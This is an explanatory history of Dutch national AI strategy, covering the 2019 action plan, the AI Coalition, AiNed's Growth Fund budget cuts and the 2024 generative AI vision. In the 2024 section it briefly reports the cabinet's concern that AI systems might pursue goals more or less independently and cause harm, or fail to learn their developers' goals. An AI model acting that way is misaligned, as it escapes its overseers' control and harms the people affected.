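# Dutch national AI strategy from the 2019 action plan to the 2026 cabinet vision

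## The 2019 action plan and the Netherlands AI Coalition

Since 2019 the Dutch government has set out its policy on artificial intelligence in a series of strategy documents. It sent the first, the Strategic Action Plan for Artificial Intelligence (SAPAI, after its Dutch title), to parliament on 8 October 2019. A government-wide vision on generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or computer code on instruction, followed in January 2024, and a broader cabinet vision in November 2026. The three documents contain aims, announcements and promises of further work, but they are not laws. Successive cabinets left much of the further work to partnerships of ministries, companies and research institutes.

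Dutch ministers usually present such policy in a letter to parliament (*Kamerbrief*), a public, numbered document that sets out for the House of Representatives what the cabinet has decided or intends to do. The House can respond with a motion, a short resolution that typically asks the cabinet to do something more. A motion is not legally binding, but ministers have to account for how they handle it, and they often write letters to parliament partly to answer motions.

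No single ministry is responsible for AI policy. In 2019 the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy dealt with innovation and business and led the work on the action plan. The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations coordinated policy on AI and fundamental rights, and the Ministry of Education, Culture and Science funded universities and research. Other ministries, including Justice, Defence and Health, handled AI in their own fields. All of them use the term "public values" (*publieke waarden*) for interests that the state must protect when people or organisations use technology. Interior minister Kajsa Ollongren listed six of them in her letter on AI and human rights, *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2019): non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, human dignity, personal autonomy and the right to a fair trial.

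### Why a plan came in 2019

By the end of 2018 the Netherlands was late in adopting a national AI strategy. A table in AINED's November 2018 report, *AI voor Nederland*, lists nineteen governments and the European Union as having an AI strategy, a budget, or at least a task force or summit, starting with Canada in March 2017. The last row lists the Netherlands with the year 2019 and a question mark. In December 2018 the European Commission published a coordinated plan for AI and called on member states to work on their own.

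AINED was a joint effort of the employers' federation VNO-NCW, the research council NWO, the applied-research organisation TNO, the top team for ICT (a public-private group that steers innovation policy for that sector) and ICAI, a network of AI labs that universities run with companies and public bodies. The Boston Consulting Group and the think tank DenkWerk supported it. The AiNed investment programme of 2021 is a different initiative with the same name.

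AINED's main argument was that starting early matters more in AI than in ordinary industries. In ordinary industries, latecomers benefit from the pioneer's lessons because staff change jobs and several firms buy the same production technique. In AI, the pioneer can keep both the training data and the trained algorithm to itself. More use then brings more data, and the lead grows. AINED's examples were Facebook, Google, Alibaba and Tencent, all platform companies with huge numbers of users. They are weak evidence for the hospitals, farms and transport networks in which the group saw Dutch opportunities. The cabinet nevertheless adopted the argument in its plan, though it said only that such a dynamic "can" arise.

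AINED asked for a national strategy and proposed targets for the following five years. It wanted 80 percent of the workforce to know how to work sensibly with AI, ten successful large-scale applications in government, twice as much reuse of public data, and a growth fund for AI companies at Invest-NL, the state investment company. It also complained that the government looked mainly at risks and too little at opportunities when making rules. AINED's report reproduced a public opinion survey by the Boston Consulting Group, in which support for government use of AI exceeded opposition by 40 percentage points for managing traffic, but opposition exceeded support by 26 points for use in the courts.

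The next push came from the Taskforce AI, whose members were VNO-NCW, its sister organisation for small firms MKB-Nederland, the Economic Affairs ministry, TNO, the ICT top team and the companies Philips, IBM, Ahold Delhaize and Seedlink. The private and research members wrote the position paper *Algoritmen die werken voor iedereen* ("Algorithms that work for everyone") and published it in July 2019, while the cabinet was still drafting its plan. They wanted more public and private investment, a large retraining programme, which they expected about three million Dutch people to need, and a coalition to connect scattered initiatives. They argued that Europe should develop AI for people, whereas the United States left it to shareholders and China to the state. They called questions about ethics and privacy legitimate, but warned that strongly restrictive rules would reduce both the social and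 the economic benefits. Because the ministry took part in preparing the paper, the work was closer to joint policy preparation than to an outside campaign.

### Principles and tracks

State secretary Mona Keijzer of Economic Affairs sent the Dutch government's *Strategisch Actieplan voor Artificiële Intelligentie* to the House in October, also on behalf of seven other ministers and state secretaries. The plan had four guiding principles. The government would work with private parties, including in the new coalition, and seek international cooperation, above all with European partners. It wanted the Netherlands to become known for applications that serve people and society, and it chose an inclusive approach that puts people at the centre and aims for trustworthy AI.

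The measures fell into three tracks. The first, on using social and economic opportunities, covered the government's own work, public problems such as health care and the energy transition, and business. Here the cabinet gave companies the leading role, saying they would determine whether the Netherlands led in AI or followed other countries. One measure was a procurement competition in which firms first study whether an idea is feasible and then build a prototype. The Justice and Interior ministries had already accepted 21 proposals for the first stage. The Foreign Ministry was to post six start-up liaison officers abroad by 2020, in places such as Singapore, Berlin and San Francisco. Five regional "smart industry hubs" would offer smaller firms training, tools and vouchers for feasibility studies.

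The second track aimed to create the right conditions: research, skills, data, networks and computing power. The government reported that the Dutch share of the world's AI publications had dropped from 4 percent to under 2 percent, mostly because other countries were publishing much more. AINED had given lower figures for the same decline. Every university with a bachelor's programme in AI had capped admissions for 2019–2020 because universities struggled to find and pay enough lecturers. The cabinet responded with €18 million for a new national supercomputer at SURF, the ICT organisation of Dutch universities and research institutes. The response also included a research agenda from NWO and a place for digital literacy in the school curriculum, with a legal basis planned for 2021. Some of the larger sums in this track had little to do with AI. For instance, the individual training budgets,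 worth more than €200 million a year, replaced an existing tax deduction and were open to anyone below pension age.

The third track, "strengthening the foundations", dealt with public values, trust, fair competition and security. To protect rights, the cabinet relied largely on existing laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation and the Dutch equal-treatment acts. It initially left companies to apply the European ethical guidelines for AI themselves, and would consider further rules if they did too little. On competition, the cabinet argued for a European regulator that could impose obligations in advance on large platforms that act as gatekeepers. The plan also included an experiment in which the labour inspectorate would run an algorithm over all job advertisements from 2018 to find age discrimination.

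Of the seven actions on public values and human rights, five were studies or explorations, including one by the Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), an advisory body that later described AI as a "system technology" comparable to electricity. The Interior ministry also set up a "transparency lab" in which public bodies could learn how to explain and account for their algorithms. It is understandable that in 2019 the cabinet had mostly open questions about controlling AI, but its firm plans for promoting AI show that it gave promotion more weight.

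### Three letters on one day

The plan was one of three documents that reached the House on 8 October. Keijzer explained what each covered in the covering letter, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2019). The action plan contained the overall approach and touched only briefly on public values. The cabinet addressed those values in a separate letter, by Ollongren, because the effects of AI on them are complex and potentially significant. The third document, a letter from the minister for Legal Protection, Sander Dekker, dealt with safeguards against the risks of data analysis by the government itself. Dekker included guidelines for public bodies that use algorithms and considered whether the law should contain such safeguards too. According to the trade magazine Computable, which drew on the ministry's explanation,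 the worry was that people cannot defend themselves against the outcome of an analysis they cannot inspect, and that such analyses can contain errors and discriminate.

Ollongren's letter also responded to the House. She presented it as enough to fulfil a June 2018 motion on digitalisation and public values, and as a partial answer to two motions from spring 2019 and a member's policy paper. For each of the six public values, she set out what could go wrong. For example, a recruitment algorithm may rate women as less suitable if it learns from records in which mostly men won promotion, and opaque algorithms make it harder for people to defend their rights in court. She also acknowledged that values and interests conflict, such as when a government weighs privacy against fraud prevention. The childcare-benefits scandal would soon show how much damage the state can do when it tries to prevent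 fraud.

The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties found existing policy fragmented in some places and overlapping in others, and promised a platform where public bodies would share knowledge and align their policies. The ministry would also use concrete cases, starting with non-discrimination, to work out how designers can turn rights into system requirements. The Interior state secretary and Dekker would examine whether regulators were equipped to supervise algorithms and whether there were gaps in that supervision. Ollongren considered it too early to say whether standards and audits worked, let alone to make them compulsory. She also thought human-centred AI could become an export product, as wind and solar technology had.

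The letter also gives the cabinet's position on artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that could carry out tasks in general and not just the one they were built for. Ollongren wrote that such systems were still in their infancy and existed "only in theory", and that experts disagreed strongly about whether and when anyone would build one. She therefore confined the letter to narrow AI, which performs a single task such as recognising images or speech. AINED had been more dismissive a year earlier, attributing the fear of machines ruling over people to science-fiction authors and Hollywood.

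The action plan followed the same line in practice. Its security chapter dealt with people who misuse or attack AI: self-learning malware, hijacked vehicles, faked audio and video, and weapons over which humans must keep "meaningful" control. None of the actions in its annex concerned general AI. This was defensible given the systems of 2019, but the cabinet did not indicate what would make it reconsider, and it assigned no ministry to follow the question.

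### What the money amounted to

On the day of the launch, Computable reported that the cabinet was spending €64 million on AI in 2019 and wanted to double this public funding, and that government and business would together invest about €2 billion over seven years.

Neither figure appears in the plan's financial annex, but the first is easy to trace approximately. There the Dutch government estimated its basic funding for AI research and innovation at about €45 million a year:

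| Channel | € million a year |
|---|---|
| Subsidies for companies in European technology programmes | 15 |
| Economic Affairs money for TNO, public-private research and regional development agencies | 11 |
| Defence research at TNO | 10 |
| Other ministries | 5 |
| Public-private research through the Education ministry and NWO | 4 |

The €18 million for the supercomputer brings the total to €63 million, so the €64 million was probably the same sum rounded slightly differently. If so, the supercomputer alone made up more than a quarter of it, and most of the rest came from existing programmes. The clearest addition in the annex was €10 million a year from the 2019 spring budget, which was for key technologies in general, not just AI.

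The total is also incomplete, because the large Dutch innovation schemes do not reserve money for particular subjects and the government could see only afterwards how much had gone to AI. In the main tax scheme for research and development, the number of approved projects whose description mentioned AI or a related term rose from 2,789 in 2014 to 7,491 in 2018, or from 1.8 to 5.8 percent of all projects. Nobody had checked whether the firms behind these projects were developing AI. Dutch participants had also received €61 million of the €986 million that the EU's Horizon 2020 programme awarded to AI-related projects between 2014 and 2017.

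The €2 billion was an even less firm commitment. Computable's article opened by saying that the cabinet and companies were going to invest it, but later described it as a total the coalition was striving for. The article didn't split the amount into public and private money. If the government had doubled its €64 million at once and kept spending at that level for seven years, it would have spent about €900 million, less than half the total. Companies and research institutes would have had to provide the rest, or the state would have had to add much more than it had announced. The plan did mention that the ministers of Economic Affairs and Finance were looking into an investment fund for long-term earning power. That idea led to the National Growth Fund, which provided the first really large sum for AI.

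### How the coalition worked

The Netherlands AI Coalition (Nederlandse AI Coalitie, NL AIC) started on the same day as the plan. Its founders were the Economic Affairs ministry, VNO-NCW and MKB-Nederland, TNO, the ICT top team and the universities. More than 60 organisations had shown interest by July, and 65, including the ministry, were taking part at the launch.

The Nederlandse AI Coalitie's action agenda for 2020 to 2023 organised its work by field of application and by five themes common to every field. The fields at first included security and justice, energy, and manufacturing, and participants could add others. The themes were skills, research and innovation, data sharing, public acceptance and inclusion, and start-ups. A working group on data sharing, for example, would develop methods that both hospitals and factories could use, so that each new project did not have to develop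 its own. The coalition also intended to build on regional initiatives. The Taskforce AI had pointed to hubs forming around security in The Hague and mobility in Rotterdam.

The coalition deliberately kept its central organisation small. A Strategy Team, the successor to the taskforce, set the strategy and annual plans and could shift priorities. Its members came from government, business, research, education, users of AI and society at large, and participants could elect five more. The working groups decided the content of their programmes within that strategy, with support from a small office. Participants had to carry out the projects themselves, under separate agreements.

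Companies with a turnover above €25 million paid €15,000 a year and other organisations €1,000, and all were expected to contribute several working days a month. Start-ups, schools and charities could ask for an exemption from the fee. The Economic Affairs ministry promised an "important" contribution towards the running costs. One of the coalition's listed activities was lobbying for additional AI funding in the Netherlands, so the ministry was helping to pay for an organisation that would ask the state for more money. A senior official of the ministry also signed the foreword to the coalition's agenda, together with the director of VNO-NCW. This is fairly normal in the Dutch tradition of public-private cooperation, but it gave the main body for carrying out the strategy an interest in expanding it.

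### Goals and follow-up

The coalition listed results by which others could judge it after three years. The measurable ones were ten applications built and tested, 400 extra researchers in AI programmes at Dutch institutes, a European knowledge and innovation centre in the Netherlands, and a place in the European top three for the success of AI start-ups. Others were harder to measure, such as recognition at home and abroad as the driving force behind the Dutch approach.

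The goals in the government's 2019 action plan describe desirable conditions, for instance that Dutch AI research "is of high quality and leading in Europe", without a starting value, a target or a date. The plan's figures apply to individual measures, such as the aim of having 200 smaller firms working on innovative ICT applications, including AI, in 2020. It is possible to check whether ministries carried out many of the actions, but much harder to tell whether the actions together brought the Netherlands closer to the goals.

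Each ministry would evaluate its own measures in its own way, and the cabinet planned no evaluation of the action plan as a whole. It called the plan an agenda that it would adjust every year, and promised to inform the House through the progress reports on its general digitalisation strategy. The coalition lasted longer than the plan, keeping its name and working groups until January 2025, when it merged with AiNed.

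## AiNed and the National Growth Fund money

The National Growth Fund (Nationaal Groeifonds), which ministers were still considering when they wrote the 2019 action plan, started in 2020 with an initial budget of €20 billion. It pays for large projects meant to raise the Dutch economy's long-term earning capacity. AI was among its first subjects. In September 2020 state secretary Keijzer submitted AiNed, an investment programme that the Economic Affairs ministry and the Netherlands AI Coalition proposed jointly.

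### How the fund decides

The ministers of Economic Affairs and Finance manage the fund. In the first round, they checked the ministries' proposals against entry criteria and passed fourteen to an independent advisory committee chaired by Jeroen Dijsselbloem, a former finance minister. The committee had ten members, including Peter Wennink, then chief executive of the chip-machine maker ASML (Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds, 2021). It judged each proposal on its expected effect on national income, its strategic justification, the quality of the plan, and how the partners would cooperate and run the project.

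The committee's advice largely determined whether a proposal got money. According to the *Brief van de Ministers van Economische Zaken en Klimaat en Financiën* (2021), the two ministers checked only whether a recommended proposal conflicted with cabinet policy. A proposal that the committee rejected could not get money in that round.

The committee could recommend money in three forms. A direct grant has no further conditions. With a conditional grant, the project gets the money once it has met specific requirements, such as enough progress in the first year. The committee recommends a reservation when it sees potential but wants a better plan or proof from an earlier phase. It then reassesses the proposal and may recommend all, part or none of the sum.

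Even a direct grant takes time to reach a laboratory or company. Parliament has to approve the budget before the fund transfers the money to the responsible ministry. *Besluit tot verlening subsidie* (du Chatenier and Netten, 2022), a subsidy decision by two officials of the Netherlands Enterprise Agency (RVO), describes these steps. RVO handles subsidies for the ministry and, sometimes with NWO, then runs the competitions or negotiates separate agreements with the recipients.

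This procedure was a useful check on AiNed, because the ministry was applying together with a coalition that it partly financed.

### From €276 million to €189 million

AiNed originally had twelve instruments to address five problems, which du Chatenier and Netten summarised: organisations shared too little data, companies and public bodies had too few innovative applications, AI specialists were scarce, the public knew little about AI, and the social and legal rules were unclear.

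In April 2021 the cabinet followed the committee's advice and set a maximum of €276 million. It granted €44 million outright and another €44 million conditionally, and reserved the remaining €188 million. Four of the twelve instruments could start immediately: the labs for ethical, legal and social aspects (ELSA labs), a talent programme, support for joining European research networks, and support for taking part in European innovation programmes.

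The committee had attached eight recommendations to the reservation. A year later, it reported in the Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds' *AiNed* (2022) that the applicants had followed five fully and three in part. It had asked them to start with one or two fields of application and a smaller budget, but they proposed four fields, six technical topics, seven regional hubs and more than ten instruments. The committee accepted that spreading AI through the economy required several regional centres, but still considered the programme fragmented. It recommended €116.5 million, and the remaining €71.5 million of the reservation lapsed.

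| Part of the reserved €188 million | Requested (€ million) | Granted (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| People and skills | 55.9 | 49.8 |
| Knowledge base | 41.2 | 41.2 |
| Chain projects | 33.2 | 5.5 |
| Networks and other items | 57.7 | 20.0 |

More than half of the cut fell on networks and other items. The applicants wanted €8.1 million for the regional hubs, €10.1 million for the coalition's national network and €5.6 million for programme management. The committee found this a lot of money for a few years of organising. The applicants had also asked for a €15 million contingency reserve. The committee thought this unnecessary because a programme of many small subsidies, unlike a construction project, is easy to keep within budget.

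The chain projects were meant to produce breakthroughs in areas where many parties have to change at once, such as an electricity grid that must cope with solar panels, wind farms and electric cars. The committee called the approach unproven and funded one project instead of six, as an experiment. It also rejected a one-day course for 35,000 people, which would have cost €6.1 million (about €174 per person), because a standalone national AI course already existed.

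The total was now €204.5 million, which still included the €44 million in conditional money from 2021. When the applicants asked for that money in 2024, they argued that the original activities needed less than planned and proposed spending €15 million of it on three new "system breakthrough projects", which were similar to the chain projects. In its *Advies voorwaardelijke toekenningen en reserveringen* (2024), the Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds objected that the application did not describe the projects' goals, the selection procedure or how the budget was built up. It refused the €15 million and cut another €0.5 million from the running costs. The cabinet accepted this in July 2024, and €15.5 million went back to the fund, according to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2024).

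| Cabinet decision | Granted | Conditional | Reserved | Maximum (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 44 | 44 | 188 | 276 |
| April 2022 | 160.5 | 44 | 0 | 204.5 |
| July 2024 | 189 | 0 | 0 | 189 |

AiNed therefore kept a little over two-thirds of the amount announced in 2021. By the end of 2025 the ministry had awarded €93.6 million to recipients, half of the grant, according to the Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds' *Jaarverslag 2025*. Payments are lower still, since recipients get advances as their projects progress. The yearly estimates in the spring 2026 budget, explained in the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Memorie van toelichting* (2026), add up to €55.8 million for 2022 to 2025. That is less than the €64 million the cabinet was reportedly spending on AI in 2019 alone. The ministry expects the largest payments in 2026 and 2027, at €35 million and €37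 million. All these amounts are budget estimates, not audited spending.

The slow start was common across the fund. The *Jaarverslag 2024* of the Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds attributed such delays to parliament's fixed schedule for approving budgets, the separate agreements each project needs, and checks against EU state aid rules. It called the delays worrying because projects lose momentum.

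### What the programme funded

The research grants are fellowships for AI scientists, and the first went mainly to researchers early in their careers. The applicants wanted the follow-up to keep senior scientists in the Netherlands, and in 2024 the committee recommended €9 million for this. It recommended another €10 million for European cooperation, to help Dutch groups join European projects and lead some of them. This part combined the earlier support for research networks and innovation programmes. In 2026 AiNed was preparing a second round of fellowships.

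AiNed tried to bring AI into companies through two larger instruments, innovation labs and learning communities. In the labs, technology partners work with small and medium-sized firms on AI applications. AiNed selected four labs from 70 proposals in 2024, at a cost of €25 million. One application estimates demand on the electricity grid and manages energy locally, so that a neighbourhood or business park puts less strain on a full network. The learning communities connect companies with vocational colleges, universities of applied sciences and research universities to teach employees about AI and keep courses relevant. AiNed chose five communities from 34 proposals, at a cost of €16 million. An early project uses AI to predict when control valves in industrial plants need maintenance.

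Competition was stiff, especially for the labs, where only one proposal in seventeen or eighteen succeeded. In its report on 2024, the committee described the €25 million as invested, but the tailor-made subsidy decisions for four innovation labs and five learning communities came only in the first quarter of 2026.

Smaller firms could apply through MIT-AI, which uses an existing innovation subsidy for small and medium-sized companies. By the end of 2025, more than 100 such firms were developing AI applications with its support. A separate scheme, Breaking Barriers, helps start-ups remove obstacles to growth.

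Of the €57.5 million that the ministry had committed by the end of 2024, €21.3 million went to the programme's own foundation, €17.7 million to universities and €11.1 million to small and medium-sized firms, the Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds reported. The foundation does not use all of its share for itself, as it also finances the regional hubs and Breaking Barriers and passes part of its budget on to others. Its first subsidy for programme management, covering 2022 to 2024, was at most €3.3 million. Still, the coordinating body was the largest recipient by 2024, after the committee had warned about the cost of organising.

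### ELSA labs and public values

The ELSA labs are the part of AiNed that deals most directly with public values. Their task is to study the conditions under which people can use AI responsibly, in response to the complaint that social and legal rules were unclear. The biased recruitment algorithm in Ollongren's 2019 letter raises legal, ethical and social questions. A lawyer would ask whether equal-treatment law permits it, and an ethicist would ask whether a corrected version would be fair. A social scientist might study how applicants are affected when many employers buy the same product.

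AiNed also intended the labs to influence the rest of the programme. In 2022 the Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds noted with approval that the applicants were using the labs' results in later activities, and that standards for sharing data, for example, would become conditions for taking part. In principle this gives ethical research more influence than the studies in the action plan had, because companies can ignore a study but must meet the conditions to get a subsidy.

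Two years later the committee considered the labs even more important, because the technology and the questions around it had become more complex. It recommended €8 million for them, but observed that the plans seemed to concentrate on the law and asked the applicants to keep the ethical and social aspects in view. This focus is a weakness, because companies and public bodies already have a strong reason to find out what the law requires, but less reason to pay for research into whether a lawful system is also desirable. Four ELSA labs received their subsidy decisions in early 2026, at the same time as the innovation labs whose work they might have informed had they been funded earlier.

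### Results so far

AiNed set more measurable goals than the 2019 action plan. Its targets were to involve about 500 small and medium-sized firms, produce about 40 AI innovations that work at least in a realistic test environment, help about 40 start-ups grow into larger companies, and train 1,250 specialist students a year. Another goal was to place the Netherlands among the world's top eight countries for AI readiness.

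The committee's annual reports are the main public account of progress. They rely largely on information from ministries and RVO, which usually get it from the project organisations. The committee verifies this information, partly in regular meetings with the ministries. This method works for counting participants and subsidies, but it can't show what companies would have done without the money.

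By the end of 2025, 161 small and medium-sized firms, about a third of the target, were taking part in AiNed, up from 96 a year earlier. The Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds gave no totals for finished innovations, start-ups that had grown or specialist students. It considered AiNed to be on schedule with its preparatory milestones and its partners' financial commitments, and expected the first concrete market results from 2026.

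Two goals have become softer. AiNed had planned to train 10,000 company employees, but agreed with the ministry to replace that number with more tailored training for each firm. Training was a large part of the case for the programme in 2022, when the committee expected thousands of people to learn to work with AI. Tailored courses may well be better, but without a number it will be harder to tell whether that has happened. For AI readiness, the aim is now to keep or improve the Dutch position. The committee acknowledged that international rankings do not correspond directly to what AiNed measures.

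Partners have also pledged less than the applicants predicted. In 2022 the applicants expected market parties to contribute €1.27 for every euro of the reserved money. By the end of 2025, all partners, including universities, had pledged €76.9 million against €93.6 million in awards, or 82 cents per euro. The comparison is rough, because the ratio differs by activity and the later figures cover the whole programme. The same accounts show "other subsidies" rising from €7.6 million to €178.1 million within a year. The committee did not explain this increase, so it is weak evidence that AiNed attracted extra money.

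None of these figures measures an effect on productivity or national income, although raising them was the reason for using the Growth Fund. By April 2022, the applicants had begun a baseline study for such a measurement and worked out a method with TNO, Statistics Netherlands and the information company Relx. The 2022 subsidy decision also scheduled a midterm evaluation for mid-2025 and a final one within six months of the programme's end.

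### AIC4NL and the end of the fund

On 1 January 2025 the AiNed foundation and the Netherlands AI Coalition merged into AI Coalitie 4 NL (AIC4NL). The coalition had brought organisations together and helped to write the proposal, while AiNed managed the resulting programme. AIC4NL, also a foundation, now does both. In 2022 the committee had asked the coalition to collect lessons from other Growth Fund projects that use AI, such as the health-data project Health-RI, and AIC4NL has inherited that task. By the end of 2024 AiNed was exchanging knowledge with some digital projects but had no concrete agreements with any of them.

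For 2026 the programme planned to start the new innovation labs, help more start-ups and select a second group of learning communities. The Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds reported that AiNed's instruments had to focus more on building a national AI industry, in line with recent advice such as the AI Delta plan and a 2025 report by Wennink, the former committee member. AiNed is due to work this advice into its projects between 2026 and 2030. The original plan aimed mainly to get hospitals, network operators and smaller firms to use AI, and the grant has not grown to cover the new goal of building an industry.

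AiNed cannot ask the Growth Fund for a second programme because the fund stopped taking new proposals in 2024, when politicians redirected the money for its fourth and fifth rounds. The largest single cut was €6.8 billion, under that year's coalition agreement. By spring 2026 the fund had only €190.7 million left to allocate, about as much as AiNed's entire grant. The ministry also had to revise its plans for the quantum programme QuantumDeltaNL, for which it had counted on another €60 million from the fourth round.

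The committee had already written in 2022 that making full use of AI would take permanent government effort, and that a temporary fund was not the right instrument for this. RVO's subsidy decision required the AiNed board to develop an exit plan. In the 2026 budget, the last payment to AiNed is €7.8 million in 2030.

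## The 2024 government-wide vision on generative AI

Between the 2019 action plan and the first Growth Fund money for AI, the childcare-benefits scandal changed the Dutch debate about algorithms. The tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments. The model it used to select applications for checks treated foreign nationality as a sign of higher risk. The third Rutte cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. The scandal was a concrete case of harm from government data analysis, whose risks Dekker's 2019 letter had discussed in general terms.

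In November 2021 the WRR published the study that the cabinet had announced in the action plan. The council called AI a "system technology", meaning that its effects would spread through society over decades and that nobody could fully predict them at the start. It set the government five tasks: replace myths about AI with realistic knowledge, make the technology work in practice, involve citizens and civil-society organisations, develop rules, and strengthen the country's international position. The cabinet endorsed the analysis in its 2022 reply and later used the term "system technology" in the opening sentence of its vision on generative AI.

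### From motion to vision

The immediate cause of the vision was OpenAI's release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. According to the Dutch government's *Overheidsbrede visie Generatieve AI*, the chatbot gained about 100 million users within two months, and more than 1.5 million people in the Netherlands were using generative AI by the time the vision was written. In March 2023 two members of parliament, Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz of the social-liberal D66 and Queeny Rajkowski of the conservative-liberal VVD, asked for an integrated vision on new AI products. The House adopted an amended version of their motion in April by a large majority.

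The interior ministry prepared the vision in sessions on health care, work, education and public administration. Municipalities, other public bodies, companies, universities, AI developers and citizens took part. One session, on ethics, took place at the broadcaster RTL. The ministry also commissioned a study from the Rathenau Institute, which researches the social effects of technology. The institute saw a real possibility that existing and announced policy would not be enough to deal with the risks.

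State secretary Alexandra van Huffelen of the Interior ministry sent the vision to the House on 18 January 2024, together with the ministers of Economic Affairs and Education. In 2019 Economic Affairs had led the work, and a separate letter had covered public values. The 2024 vision took those values as its starting point, and the Interior ministry signed first. The fourth Rutte cabinet had fallen in July 2023 and was only a caretaker. The ministers left decisions on possible new measures and their funding to the next cabinet, in a footnote to the covering letter, the Dutch government's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2024).

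### Opportunities and risks

Following the Rathenau Institute, the cabinet described three uses of generative AI: producing things such as texts, designs and computer code; learning, for example by asking for practice questions; and solving problems, such as finding new medicines or battery materials. The cabinet expected higher productivity, including in small firms that previously could not afford certain financial or legal work.

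The Dutch government cited estimates by the research organisation Epoch that the computing power used to train models was growing fourfold every year, while algorithms became 2.5 times as efficient. Together, these amount to a tenfold annual increase in effective computing power. The government concluded that models would become much more capable, and noted that some could already plan and carry out a series of tasks on their own.

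The vision listed many risks. Models can reproduce prejudices in their training data, reveal or infer personal information, and copy protected work. They can make disinformation cheaper to produce and more convincing. People may lose skills that they leave to a machine. The cabinet also considered automated cyberattacks, help with making viruses, and accidents in important processes, including the possibility that AI systems would pursue goals more or less independently and cause harm. The 2019 plan had not included this last risk.

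The cabinet acknowledged that American companies had the computing power, data and staff, and that Dutch organisations had almost no chance of joining them at the forefront. The Netherlands did have a strong position elsewhere in the supply chain. The American company Nvidia designed more than 75 percent of the most advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC produced them with lithography machines made almost entirely in the Netherlands.

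Some of the analysis was weaker than the rest. In the vision, the cabinet relied on most economists' expectation that total employment would not fall, while allowing for temporary unemployment and greater inequality. But in the covering letter, it warned that generative AI could lead to unemployment in both the short and the long term. The vision also puts the cooling water used for a chatbot conversation at 50 milligrams and equates this with a bottle of water, although 50 milligrams is about one drop.

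### Four principles

The first principle was that people should develop and use generative AI safely. The Dutch government wanted to limit misuse, accidents and "systemic" risks, meaning broad disruptions such as sudden changes in the labour market or in military power. It acknowledged that nobody could predict when a model would behave in unwanted ways, or verify that it had correctly learned the goals its developers gave it. Internationally, the cabinet argued for audits of the most advanced models before their release. It also wanted rules on when developers may share the weights of large models, the learned numbers that let others run and alter them.

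The second principle, fairness, covered compliance with the law, equal access, non-discrimination, transparency and decent pay for the workers who label training data. The third was that generative AI should serve human wellbeing and autonomy. The cabinet encouraged medical uses, for instance, but thought replacing some forms of human contact could make people lonely.

Under the fourth principle, generative AI had to contribute to sustainability and prosperity. The cabinet wanted it to relieve staff shortages and, where possible and desirable, to take over tasks completely. It also promised that the government would not use the technology if it did great damage to people and the planet, but gave no threshold for such damage.

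The principles give little guidance on what should happen when they conflict. The cabinet made a choice in only a few cases, including open-source models. Outsiders can examine such models more easily, but they can also remove the safety measures. The government therefore adopted the rule "open source, unless" and added that transparency must not compromise safety.

### Six lines of action

The cabinet grouped its measures into six lines of action:

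| Line of action | Examples |
|---|---|
| Working together | Pilots with generative AI in public services, 2024–2026; exploring membership of a European alliance for language technology |
| Following developments closely | A monitor of generative AI in government; advice from the Social and Economic Council (SER) on AI and work |
| Shaping and applying the law | Introducing the EU AI Act, 2024–2027; checking whether copyright and privacy law are still adequate |
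| Increasing knowledge and skills | Guidance for civil servants; stricter purchasing conditions |
| Innovating | An open Dutch language model, GPT-NL; a government team that builds tools to test models for bias |
| Supervision and enforcement | Evaluating whether regulators have enough knowledge, staff and money |

The clearest investment was GPT-NL, which TNO, SURF and the Netherlands Forensic Institute were to develop with €13.5 million from the Economic Affairs ministry and its agency RVO. It was meant to give public bodies and others a model whose data and workings they could inspect. It can hardly have been meant to compete with the largest models, given what the cabinet had written about the American lead.

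The Dutch government had money for the existing and new measures, but not for those it was "exploring" or "investigating". These included some of the more ambitious ideas, such as an AI advisory body at the highest level and a public facility for testing AI. As in 2019, much of the policy on controlling AI consisted of studying which policies to adopt. This was harder to defend by 2024, because more than a million Dutch people were already using the technology.

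### The role of the EU AI Act

The cabinet relied mainly on the EU AI Act for binding rules. Negotiators had reached a political agreement on the act on 8 December 2023, six weeks before the vision. The act applies directly in all member states and imposes heavier duties as the risk increases. It bans some practices and sets strict requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment and law enforcement. Providers of chatbots and image generators must make clear when people are dealing with AI or AI-made content.

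The act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and underlie most generative AI. Their developers must give technical information to companies that build on the models and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risks", must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these rules and can have a model taken off the market.

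The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2024), the record of the House's written exchange with the cabinet, gives a timetable for the EU AI Act, which would take effect in stages from 1 August 2024. The bans would apply after 6 months, the rules for general-purpose models after 12, and the rules for high-risk systems after 24 or 36. The Netherlands also needed a national law to appoint regulators, and the cabinet expected to send the bill to the House in 2025.

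A European law made sense because the companies concerned sell the same models throughout the EU, and a single small country has little power over them. It also made Dutch policy on the most powerful models dependent on an office in Brussels and on codes of practice that did not yet exist. Systems used only for military purposes or for research fall outside the act.

### Questions from parliament

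The House's committee on digital affairs sent its questions on 16 February 2024, with eight parties taking part. Van Huffelen answered on 27 June, days before a new cabinet took office.

GroenLinks-PvdA, the alliance of greens and social democrats, made the most fundamental objection. It said the vision didn't choose clearly between opportunities and risks, and it wanted far-reaching market regulation before the Netherlands made full use of the technology. Van Huffelen replied that the AI Act required safe systems and that public bodies had tools for assessing the effects of algorithms on human rights. She didn't say whether regulation or wider use should come first.

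The same party asked whether growing dependence on foreign technology companies contradicted the aim of digital autonomy. Van Huffelen replied that if Dutch organisations stopped using foreign models, they would miss the newest technology and the innovation that builds on it, and end up with less autonomy. This is a serious argument for using the models now, but it doesn't show how the dependence would decrease. The cabinet pointed to European supercomputers, AiNed and other existing programmes as ways to reduce it.

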